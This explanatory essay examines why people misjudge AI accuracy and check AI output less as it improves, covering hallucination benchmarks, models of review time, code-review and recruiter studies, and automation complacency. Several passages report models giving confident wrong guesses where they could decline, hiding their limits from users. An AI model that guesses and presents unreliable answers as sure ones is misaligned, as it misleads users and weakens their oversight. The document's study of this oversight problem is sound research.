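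More recent experiments suggest that people can predict AI behaviour to some extent but make systematic errors. Participants in *Neural Transparency* (2025) wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions were related to its behaviour, but they overestimated the good traits and underestimated the bad ones. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) finds that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. Neither study measures whether people can tell which factual questions a current model will get right.

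Popowski et al. (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, had people predict the output of algorithms that ranked items by various rules. Participants predicted better when their idea of the rule was closer to the real one. Applying the right rule was rarely difficult, but for every algorithm except one that ranked by likes, most participants had the wrong rule in mind. A language model's errors may follow no rule simple enough to find, which would make them even harder to predict.

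*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites an experiment in which players who judged an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more often. Overall, the newer evidence suggests that people still misjudge AI, but it doesn't suggest that they misjudge stronger models more than weaker ones.

### How often current models guess

A user's task is easier if a model admits when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. It defines a model's *hallucination rate* as

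wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate excludes questions the model answers correctly, so a rate of 50% means that the model gives wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

The rates differ widely between current models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. GPT-6.2 Astra also got more of the questions right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model that answers many questions correctly can still guess often.

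A model can have a low rate and still know little. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The rate can also rise from one model to the next while the number of wrong answers falls. If a model fails on 40 questions in 100 and guesses on half of those, it gives 20 wrong answers. If its successor fails on 30 and guesses on 59% of those, it gives about 18.

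The published figures allow a rough estimate of the outcomes for 100 questions. The company's score is right answers minus wrong answers, which suits a user with L = 1. The last column shows the result for a user with L = 5 who accepts every answer, with declined and partial answers counted as zero.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Published score (L = 1) | Result if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
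| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | −21 |

Carbon gets ten more questions right than Argon, but it gives more than twice as many wrong answers. A user who accepts every answer is worse off with Carbon if a wrong answer does her more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good. This can happen even if she has no false beliefs. About 93% of the answers she gets from Carbon are right, so with L = 5 she is correct to accept them, but she would have done slightly better with Argon.

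Vafa and colleagues' definition of a dominant model has a gap because it counts a wrong answer and an "I don't know" as equally bad. A new model can therefore dominate an old one even if it replaces hundreds of refusals with wrong guesses. For a user who acts on the guesses, the new model is better only on average, and it can leave her worse off even if she asks the same questions as before.

These figures probably overstate how often people get wrong answers in everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and an assistant that can search the web has less need to guess. Models have also improved a lot on this kind of test. The Decoder reported in *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* that when the test first appeared, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best score was 13. Carbon scored 54 on the updated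 version.

### Judging a strong model from a few answers

Guessing makes a model hard to judge because it hides the model's limits. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 questions in 100. One declines the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets them all wrong. A user tries five questions without checking the answers. The first model will decline at least one of them 92% of the time, so she will probably notice that it can't answer everything. The second will give her five plausible answers every time.

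She could check the answers, but people are not very good at noticing mistakes. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* describes research in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. In another study, people assumed that code written by a language model was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs.

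A user who tries only a few questions learns little about a strong model, even if she checks every answer perfectly. If a model is right 60% of the time, five answers in a row will all be right only 8% of the time, so she will usually catch a mistake. If it is right 98% of the time, she will see five right answers 90% of the time and learn nothing about where its mistakes are. A strong model also fails less often on questions that people find easy, the failures that would make her most cautious.

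The answers she does see may also be to a different kind of question from the ones she asks later. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, half about reasoning and half about knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. A user who tried both models on reasoning problems would find them equally accurate and would expect too much of both when she asked for facts.

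The consequences become less serious as a model improves, at least when mistakes do little harm. In Gans's bridge example, doubling the number of pylons halves every span. Someone walking across still spends 80% of the way on the long spans, but the average span she experiences falls to 3.4 metres. She can tolerate 6 metres, so she no longer needs to know where the pylons are. Similarly, a user with L = 1 can safely trust a model on every kind of question where it is right more than half the time.

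A user with L = 99 can't rely on this. To be 95% confident that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time on one kind of question, she would have to check about 300 answers of that kind without finding a mistake. She could use the model's stated confidence instead, although *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that this differed from accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

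## Workers who review too little as the AI improves

A person who asks a language model a question can accept or ignore the answer. A worker who gets drafts or code from an AI also decides how long to check each piece before passing it on. Qi and Wang model how long a worker chooses to check as the AI improves.

### How long to review

In the model, a worker has a fixed number of hours and can spread them over as many projects as she likes. Each project takes a set-up time t₀, such as the time a programmer needs to explain what the code should do. The AI then makes an attempt, which is right with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the AI's *scale*, a logarithmic measure of its model size, data and computing power, and α is how much scale helps with this kind of work.

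The worker can't tell in advance whether the attempt is right, so she spends time t reviewing it. If it is wrong, she fixes it with probability 1 − e^(−t). Her output, in successful projects per hour, is therefore

(1 − e^(−αs − t)) / (t + t₀)

She knows s, because she can see the model's version and price, but she has to guess α.

The gain per hour from further review equals the chance that the project is still wrong. The worker could spend that time on other projects instead, so she should stop reviewing when that chance has fallen to her output per hour. With no AI and a set-up time of one hour, she works on each project for another 1.15 hours. About 68% of her projects succeed, and her output is 0.318 per hour.

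A better AI lowers the chance of failure from the start, so she stops reviewing sooner and takes on more projects. If she knows α, a better AI can only raise her output, because more of her projects would succeed even if she kept her old review time, and she changes that time only when doing so raises her output further. At αs = 0.2, she reviews for 51 minutes and her output is 0.351. At αs = 0.693, the AI is right half the time, she doesn't need to review, and her output is 0.5.

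### When she overestimates the AI

Now suppose she believes that α is 3.5 times its true value, a factor used only for illustration. The table also includes a worker who underestimates α by the same factor.

| αs | AI's true success rate | Rate the overestimating worker believes | Output with correct belief | Output if she overestimates α | Output if she underestimates α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
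| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 16% | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 30% | 0.334 | 0.316 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 0.351 | 0.181 | 0.348 |
| 0.3 | 26% | 65% | 0.372 | 0.259 | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 83% | 0.424 | 0.393 | 0.394 |
| 0.693 | 50% | 91% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.425 |

As the AI improves, the overestimating worker's output first rises slightly, to 0.322, then falls. It returns to the no-AI level when the AI is right about 9% of the time and reaches its lowest point, 0.180, just before αs = 0.2, where she stops reviewing. From then on her output equals the AI's success rate, so it rises again, passing the no-AI level at 32% and matching the well-informed worker's output at 50%.

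In one case, an update takes the AI from 5% to 18%. If the worker had kept reviewing each project for 53 minutes, her output would have risen from 0.322 to 0.351, which is almost exactly the best she could have done. This direct effect is +0.029. Instead she stops reviewing, which nearly doubles the number of projects she starts but cuts the share that succeed from 61% to 18%, for a delegation effect of −0.170.

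A much smaller error is enough to cause some harm. With a one-hour set-up, she stops reviewing when she thinks the AI is right half the time. If she overestimates α by a factor of more than about 1.8, the AI's true success rate is then below 32%, and she does worse than she would alone. If she overestimates it by a factor of between about 1.4 and 1.8, improvements in the AI lower her output for a stretch, but it stays above what she would produce alone.

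These success rates are low for a current coding model, and in the example the harm disappears once the AI is right half the time. But that threshold depends on the short set-up. If set-up takes nine hours, a failed project wastes far more time, so a well-informed worker keeps reviewing until the AI is right 90% of the time. A worker who overestimates α by 3.5 stops reviewing when the AI is right only 48% of the time, and her output is then a third lower than it would be without the AI.

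The limit also depends on failures being harmless. Qi and Wang count a failed project as worth zero, but faulty code can do damage. If each failure loses as much as a success earns, and set-up again takes an hour, review is worthwhile until the AI is right 75% of the time. The overestimating worker stops reviewing at 33%. She then loses 0.35 an hour, when she could have earned 0.24 by working alone.

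### Why underestimating it is safer

A worker who underestimates the AI reviews for too long. When the AI improves, more of her projects succeed, and she rightly shortens her reviews. Both effects raise her output, so it never falls, but it grows more slowly, to 0.425 instead of 0.5 in the last row of the table. Even if she thought the AI was never right and so always reviewed for 1.15 hours, her output would grow from 0.318 to 0.392.

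The two effects oppose each other for a worker who overestimates the AI. She already reviews too little, and each improvement makes her review even less.

### The firm's profit

The firm pays for the AI on every project, even those that fail. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the firm and the AI costs it half of αs per project. When the update takes the AI from 5% to 18%, the overestimating worker's output falls by 44%, but the firm's profit falls by 74%, from 0.309 to 0.081, because she starts nearly twice as many projects and the AI costs four times as much on each.

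Because the worker doesn't pay for the AI, the firm would like her to take on fewer projects and review each one for longer, even if her beliefs are correct. A worker who underestimates the AI does both by mistake. At αs = 0.4, if she puts α at half its true value, her output is 0.386 and the firm's profit is 0.278. Correcting her belief raises her output to 0.396 but lowers the profit to 0.265. Qi and Wang find that the correction can raise profit instead if she underestimates the AI so badly that she reviews for longer than the firm would like.

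The firm could also charge her for part of the AI's cost, which would make her review more. If she overestimates the AI, a high enough charge can raise her earnings, because she stops using the AI and earns what she would alone.

### Over-delegation with correct beliefs

A worker with no false beliefs can also check less than her institution would want, as in the earlier example from Huang and colleagues. In their model, a better AI can cause this. The worker again succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%.

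Suppose a worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors, and the effort of doing the task lowers her payoff by 1. With the paper's payoffs, she does the task herself because that gives her 3.5, while delegating it unchecked gives her 3.1. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating gives her 3.8, so she delegates, and her institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. She has made no mistake and is better off, so the institution bears the whole loss.

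If the AI had stayed at 65% but she had wrongly believed it had improved, she would still have delegated. Her payoff would have fallen to 3.1 and the institution's to 4.9.

Overestimating the AI's accuracy also leads more workers to delegate. A correctly informed worker who is poor at checking delegates if doing the task herself would take more than 1.4 units of effort. That threshold falls to 0.7 if she believes the AI is right 70% of the time and rises to 2.1 if she believes it is right 60% of the time.

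Getting slightly better at checking can lower quality too. A worker may then switch from doing the task herself to delegating it with some checking, before she checks well enough to make up for the AI's extra errors.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an older AI. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. Over-delegation would produce this pattern, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

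*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how this problem affects organisations. As an AI becomes more reliable, its failures become rare but remain unpredictable, and it can cost an organisation more to motivate people to look for them. Here too, staff may check a better AI less without holding any false belief about it, so a firm can't conclude from reduced checking that they overrate the AI.

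### How much depends on the assumptions

Qi and Wang's worker overestimates α by the same factor at every scale, but the harm doesn't require this exact pattern. When the AI's success rate rises from 5% to 18%, the worker in the example loses output if she estimates the new rate at more than 38%. Overestimating α by a constant factor of 3.5 would put her estimate at 50%, so she could make a considerably smaller error and still lose output.

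The pattern does affect when the harm comes. If she overestimates αs by a fixed 0.5 from the beginning, most of the harm comes when she adopts the AI. She reviews too little even when the AI is useless, so her output immediately drops from 0.318 to 0.221. Later improvements to the AI lower it further, to 0.176.

Qi and Wang argue that she could go on believing this, because AI performance varies from task to task, new models arrive every few months, and people often find out whether the AI was right only when they follow it. These are good reasons why she might not learn α precisely. But in the example her output also falls by almost half, which is hard to miss. She is more likely to keep the belief if failures show up late, as software faults often do, or if she has another explanation for them.

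The weakest assumption seems to be that the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose half of the AI's errors look right to her however long she reviews them. At αs = 0.2, a worker who knows α but doesn't know that she can't catch these errors gets an output of 0.225, well below the 0.318 she would get alone. Even the ideal amount of review would give her only 0.229, so she would do better not to use the AI. Her mistake about what her own review can achieve is enough to harm her, even though she is right about how often the AI succeeds.

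AI output appears to affect the judgement of the people who check it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when a suggestion attributed to AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Someone who reviews this way will miss any error that the tests don't catch.

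Extra effort can still catch errors. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed plausible but wrong changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The models accepted fewer of these changes at high effort than at low effort. The reviewers were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person gains from another hour of review.

The last assumption, that all projects are alike, matters less. If projects differ but the worker can't tell which ones the AI gets wrong, only the average failure rate affects her choice, so nothing changes. If she can tell, she reviews only the difficult ones. For example, if the AI is right on 18% of projects and she knows which, her best output is 0.384 instead of 0.351. This advantage disappears if she trusts the AI on the wrong projects. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on AI more for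 harder tasks, even where it was less accurate.

### Evidence from code review

Software is a good place to look for these effects because GitHub, a website where programmers share code, records reviews. A programmer or an AI agent submits a *pull request* (a proposed change), and other people can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it.

In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

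In the same projects, approval of human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't simply become more lenient with everybody. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people got used to approving the agents' work and inspected it less.

The agents' code may also have improved, since all four main agents received updates during the year. Better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Approval rose with the number of AI pull requests a person had reviewed, and hardly at all with the date, which counts against this explanation. But Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, so they can't tell whether the reviewers relaxed too much or had been too strict at the start.

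They also studied only pull requests that people reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset and found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest.

The trend seems to have continued with newer models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code grew while human review comments per line fell. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam presumably knows the models better than most users do, so he is unlikely to have changed his habits out of ignorance of the AI.

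Workload is another possible reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows developers at one company for 28 months, points out that more pull requests mean more work for reviewers. A team with a growing backlog may review each change less even if it knows exactly how often the AI is wrong. In Qi and Wang's model, a well-informed worker also spends less time on each project as the AI improves, so a fall in review time is not evidence of a false belief.

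*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 64.9% said they initially trusted AI pull requests less than human ones, while 10.9% trusted them more. This gap in trust was slightly smaller among people who had reviewed more AI pull requests. Reviewers who trust an AI less than a colleague can still trust it too much, but the survey makes it harder to assume that reviewers generally start out overestimating the AI.

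Studies of code quality don't show that better tools have made code worse. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), which summarises earlier research, open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, worked faster for a while but had lasting increases of 30% in warnings from automatic code checks and 41% in code complexity. For projects that adopted AI agents, which can write whole changes themselves, the increases were about 18% and 39%.

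*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), the study of Cursor itself, found broadly the same pattern in projects that adopted the editor before it gained an agent and in those that adopted it afterward. If reviewers had overestimated the tools more as the tools improved, the loss of quality should have grown. But warnings and complexity are only rough signs of defects, and none of these studies recorded what reviewers believed about the AI. Testing Qi and Wang's prediction would require following the same reviewers before and after they switched to a better model, and measuring their beliefs about it, the time they spent on each change and the faults they missed.

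## Recruiters given a better screening algorithm

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) describes a field experiment that gave recruiters screening algorithms of different quality and recorded how long they spent on their work and how many mistakes they made. It reports that recruiters with a more accurate algorithm judged job applicants less well than recruiters with a less accurate one. Dell'Acqua argues that the better algorithm made them careless. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears, and because he told the recruiters how accurate their algorithm was, they could have become careless without holding a false belief.

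### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing website and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to choose applicants to interview based only on mathematical ability, and could choose as many as they liked. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters clicked buttons to open parts of each CV, which let him record their clicks as well as the time they spent. He paid them their usual rate, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

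One randomly chosen group of recruiters had no algorithm. The others had an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Every recruiter judged four applications alone and then eight with her assigned algorithm, if she had one, and learned after each application whether she had been right. The results cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check and their judgments of the last 32 applications, for which they received no feedback.

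The figures below add each algorithm's estimated effect to the average of the group without one.

| | No algorithm | 75% algorithm | 85% algorithm | Perfect algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Decisions that followed the algorithm | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
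| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Users of the stronger algorithm made one percentage point fewer right decisions than users of the weaker one, which could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from about four points worse to two points better. The headline result therefore depends on the second row, which scores decisions from 1 (confident and wrong) to 10 (confident and right). The gap on that measure is 0.2 points and only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance, but an employer who only wants to interview the right people would care about the share of right decisions.

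The difference in time is much clearer, but it arises because recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent ten seconds longer on each application than everybody else. Recruiters with the stronger algorithm spent about as long as recruiters with none. If a good algorithm made people less attentive, the group without one should have taken the longest.

The weaker algorithm raised accuracy by 3.1 points among recruiters who said they had considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the rest. With the perfect algorithm, the experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the rest gained 16.8. Dell'Acqua thinks both differences arose because experienced recruiters were more inclined to rely on their own judgement.

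In 2026, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cited the study as a 2022 working paper, and nobody appears to have published a replication.

### Saving effort with correct beliefs

Dell'Acqua's model has one recruiter and an algorithm that gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. The algorithm's precision is a number a. Good applicants' scores have density a·s^(a−1), and the others' have density a·(1 − s)^(a−1). If a = 1, the scores are noise. As a grows, good applicants' scores crowd towards 1 and the others' towards 0. If a share p of all applicants are good, the probability that this one is good is

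s^(a−1)·p / (s^(a−1)·p + (1 − s)^(a−1)·(1 − p))

The recruiter can decide on that probability alone, or she can read the application carefully, which always gives her the right answer but takes effort that lowers her payoff by C. A right decision is worth 1 to her, so careful reading gives her 1 − C, and she reads only when the probability is between C and 1 − C.

The recruiter makes no mistakes if the algorithm is useless, because she reads everything herself, or if it is perfect, because she can rely on its scores without reading anything. In between, she sometimes accepts a misleading score, so as the algorithm's precision rises, the accuracy of the joint decisions first falls and then recovers.

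The next table shows an example in which half the applicants are good and C = 0.1. In the last two rows, the recruiter is wrong about the algorithm.

| Algorithm's own accuracy | Accuracy she believes it has | Applications she reads carefully | Right decisions | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 100% | 100% | 0.900 |
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 99.0% | 0.910 |
| 85% | 85% | 49% | 98.4% | 0.935 |
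| 95% | 95% | 16% | 99.1% | 0.975 |
| 75% | 85% | 56% | 95.2% | 0.896 |
| 85% | 75% | 75% | 99.8% | 0.923 |

When the recruiter knows the algorithm's true accuracy and it improves from 75% to 85%, she makes slightly more mistakes, but her payoff rises because she values the effort she saves more than avoiding those extra mistakes. The employer is worse off because it doesn't benefit from her saved effort.

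If the recruiter instead thinks an algorithm is right 85% of the time when it is right only 75% of the time, she delegates too much and ends up with 0.896, less than she would get with no algorithm. Her employer loses too. Her error resembles that of the worker who overestimates the AI and cuts her review time.

The last row illustrates Dell'Acqua's second theorem, that undue distrust of the algorithm makes joint decisions more accurate. The recruiter reads more than is in her own interest, which benefits her employer. The theorem assumes that careful reading is infallible. Dell'Acqua points out that this excludes a recruiter who trusts her own judgement over a better algorithm.

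His experiment was meant to match the rows where beliefs are correct. The instructions told recruiters that the recommendations had been correct in "about 85% of cases" or "about 75% of cases", and that the mistakes were in close calls. Recruiters could learn little more from the practice round, because in eight applications the stronger algorithm would be right about seven times and the weaker one six.

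The recruiters also had less to gain from checking the stronger algorithm. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the last 32 applications, each right decision was worth about 62 cents, and a recruiter would earn $5 by catching all of the weaker algorithm's errors but only $3 by catching all of the stronger one's. A recruiter who checked less for that reason made no mistake, and the employer bore most of the loss. A fall in joint accuracy would therefore not by itself show that anybody had misjudged the algorithm. Some recruiters may have doubted the numbers Dell'Acqua gave them. He asked them afterwards whether they had trusted the algorithm and thought they could improve on its scores, but he doesn't report their answers.

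### Too little trust instead of too much

In the blog post *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) questions whether the recruiters were careless. By his reading of the tables, they were 72.3% accurate with no algorithm, 75.4% with the weaker one and 74.4% with the stronger one. The stronger algorithm would have scored 85% alone, so the recruiters who used it lowered its accuracy by about 11 points. Those with the weaker algorithm about matched the 75% it would have scored alone. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

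Collins's figures match the tables, except in one sentence that gives the stronger algorithm's 85% as the weaker one's. They also contradict a popular account he quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which reports that recruiters with the stronger algorithm made worse decisions than recruiters with none. Those with the algorithm did about two points better, though that could be chance too.

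The 11-point shortfall is the most important part of the criticism because saving effort can't explain it. A recruiter with the stronger algorithm could have accepted every recommendation without opening a CV, been right 85% of the time, and earned a bigger bonus for less work.

Dell'Acqua's model leads to the same conclusion when careful reading is sometimes wrong. Recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time. If careful reading is that accurate and the illustration's other assumptions stay the same, a well-informed recruiter would be right between 75% and 80% of the time with the weaker algorithm and between 85% and 87% with the stronger one, however much she dislikes effort. The real recruiters were about this accurate with the weaker algorithm but far less accurate with the stronger one.

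Dell'Acqua told recruiters using the perfect algorithm that its recommendations had been correct more than 99% of the time. They still spent nearly as long on each application as recruiters with no algorithm, and they overrode 15% of the recommendations, always wrongly.

Judging by the share of decisions that followed the stronger algorithm, recruiters overrode roughly 26 recommendations in 100 applications, correcting 8 errors and spoiling 18 right answers. The same arithmetic implies, oddly, that they corrected 24 of the weaker algorithm's 25 errors while spoiling 23 right answers. People who are right only 72% of the time alone are unlikely to catch nearly every error. If they had ignored the algorithm completely, and their errors were independent of its errors, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, but in the table they followed it only 53% of the time. "Following"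 may therefore mean something narrower than reaching the same decision, or the statistical adjustments may have shifted the figure. The 11-point shortfall doesn't depend on this measure.

Dell'Acqua also used the random assignment to estimate how following the algorithm more often affects accuracy, comparing users of the stronger and weaker algorithms. The estimate is a 4-point drop in correct decisions, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two groups followed advice of different quality.

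Collins also objects to the wording of the instructions. Recruiters read that the stronger algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the employer was "very pleased" with it. For the weaker algorithm, the words were "well", "some mistakes" and "pleased". Collins suspects that any difference came from these words and that the percentages had no effect. He suggests describing the good algorithm in the bad one's words, which might keep people alert without making the algorithm worse. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

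These data can't settle the wording objection, because every recruiter with a given algorithm read the same description. The objection applies to the comparison between the groups, not to the shortfall within each group. Excessive praise can't explain why people overrode a nearly infallible algorithm.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran what seems to be the closest later test. In 2024, they asked Americans to judge whether statements were true and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. In the second stage, with 2,000 participants, people spent about 8% less time on each statement when they saw these estimates, but they judged 72.3% of statements correctly, up from 68.9% without them. People worked less when the AI was confident, but the better information more than made up for it.

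As in Dell'Acqua's experiment, participants also overrode good advice. Following GPT-4o every time would have given 73.3% accuracy, and when it was confident, people did worse than they would have by accepting its answer. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

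Professionals may behave differently. In an earlier experiment that Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, the main problem was that radiologists distrusted the AI. According to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that AI outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who used it did about as well as those who didn't. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could have trusted their AI too much or too little.

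Participants in the fact-checking experiment saw one AI's varying confidence instead of working with better and worse AIs, so the experiment is not a replication. GPT-4o is also now an old model. Using the same data on people, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best division of work between people and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

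### Paying people to stay alert

Dell'Acqua offered every group the same bonus. An employer who wanted more careful checking could offer a larger one, but would then face the rising cost of vigilance that Bastani and Cachon (2025) call the human–AI contracting paradox. The paradox arises because the employer can't see how hard people are checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A worker who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), at a cost to herself of c(e). If her employer pays her R for each right answer, effort gains her

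R·p·q(e) − c(e)

The recruiter's effort changes the answer only when the AI is wrong, so her expected reward for effort is proportional to p, the probability of an AI error. To keep her effort the same as p falls, R, the payment per right answer, must rise in proportion to 1/p. Suppose she catches a share q(e) = e of the errors, and her effort costs her c(e) = e²/2. For her to catch half of the errors, R must be 2 if the AI is wrong 25% of the time and 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Her effort costs her only 0.125 in both cases.

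Yin and colleagues prove that more sophisticated pay rules don't avoid the problem. If pay depends only on how accurate the answers are, including answers the employer checks at random, pay must still grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

A sensible employer will eventually stop paying workers to stay vigilant. In the following illustration, q and c are the same as before, a right answer is worth 20 to the firm, and the firm chooses the most profitable payment.

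| AI's error rate | Payment per right answer | Errors the worker catches | Right answers | Firm's profit | Worker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 16.0 | 3.5 |
| 22% | 1.9 | 43% | 87% | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 80% | 16.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 90% | 18.0 | 0 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 20%, the share of right answers also falls, from 100% to 80%. The firm earns as much as before because it no longer pays for checking, but the worker loses everything she made from the bonus. At a 22% error rate, both are worse off than at 25%, even though both know exactly how good the AI is.

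A firm in that position might keep the older system. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists this among the choices a rational employer might make, along with delaying a more advanced AI or using one without oversight and accepting occasional failures. If those failures harm customers or patients rather than the firm, going without oversight will look better to the firm than it should.

### Training an AI on the user's own priorities

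A loss can also begin before anyone uses the AI. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies a common way of aligning a classifier with the people it serves. Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm, so a developer may train the classifier by weighting errors on pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as errors on other cases.

They compared this with training the same classifier without weights and adjusting its predictions afterwards. If the classifier puts the probability of pneumonia at q, and pneumonia has weight w against 1 for no pneumonia, the adjusted prediction is

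w·q / (w·q + 1 − q)

On chest X-rays with several possible findings, adjusting afterwards worked better even by the weighted measure. The loss averaged 0.749 over five training runs instead of 0.805, about 7% lower, and the resulting classifications were worth about 6% more by the user's own priorities. Autor and colleagues tried seven combinations of data and weights, some with ordinary photographs. Adjusting afterwards lowered the weighted loss in all seven, by 1.4% to 27%, but in two the final classifications were no better on average.

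Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn both to estimate how likely pneumonia is and to choose what to report. The weights help with the second but can weaken the incentive to learn the first. With w = 99, a patient whose true probability is 10% gets a weighted prediction of 92%, and one whose true probability is 50% gets 99%. These predictions are so close that training does little to reward the classifier for telling the two patients apart.

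A doctor who knows exactly how accurate the weighted classifier is, and uses it as well as anyone could, still gets less from it than from an unweighted classifier that is later adjusted to her priorities. This is a direct effect in the earlier accounting. The developer holds the false belief, assuming that building in the doctor's priorities from the start can only help her. Her priorities still have to be included at some stage, because the unweighted classifier did significantly worse than the weighted one when Autor and colleagues skipped the later adjustment.

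## Operators and drivers watching reliable automation

Dell'Acqua's recruiters had to decide on every applicant, whereas someone who watches an autopilot or a chemical plant rarely has to decide anything, because the automation runs by itself and she steps in only when it fails. *Automation complacency* is poorer monitoring by a person who has come to expect the automation to work. It amounts to partial delegation, since she checks fewer of the machine's actions.

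In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this kind of monitoring is so hard. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes watching the machine and taking over if something goes wrong. Earlier experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making the operator write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator may also be unable to judge the machine's decisions, since a computer can decide faster and take more into account than a person can.

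Taking over is hard too. An operator who hasn't run the process by hand for a long time loses skill at it, and she has to step in just when something unusual is happening. In the earlier accounting, what she achieves on her own, u(x), falls because the machine usually handles x so well that she gets little practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

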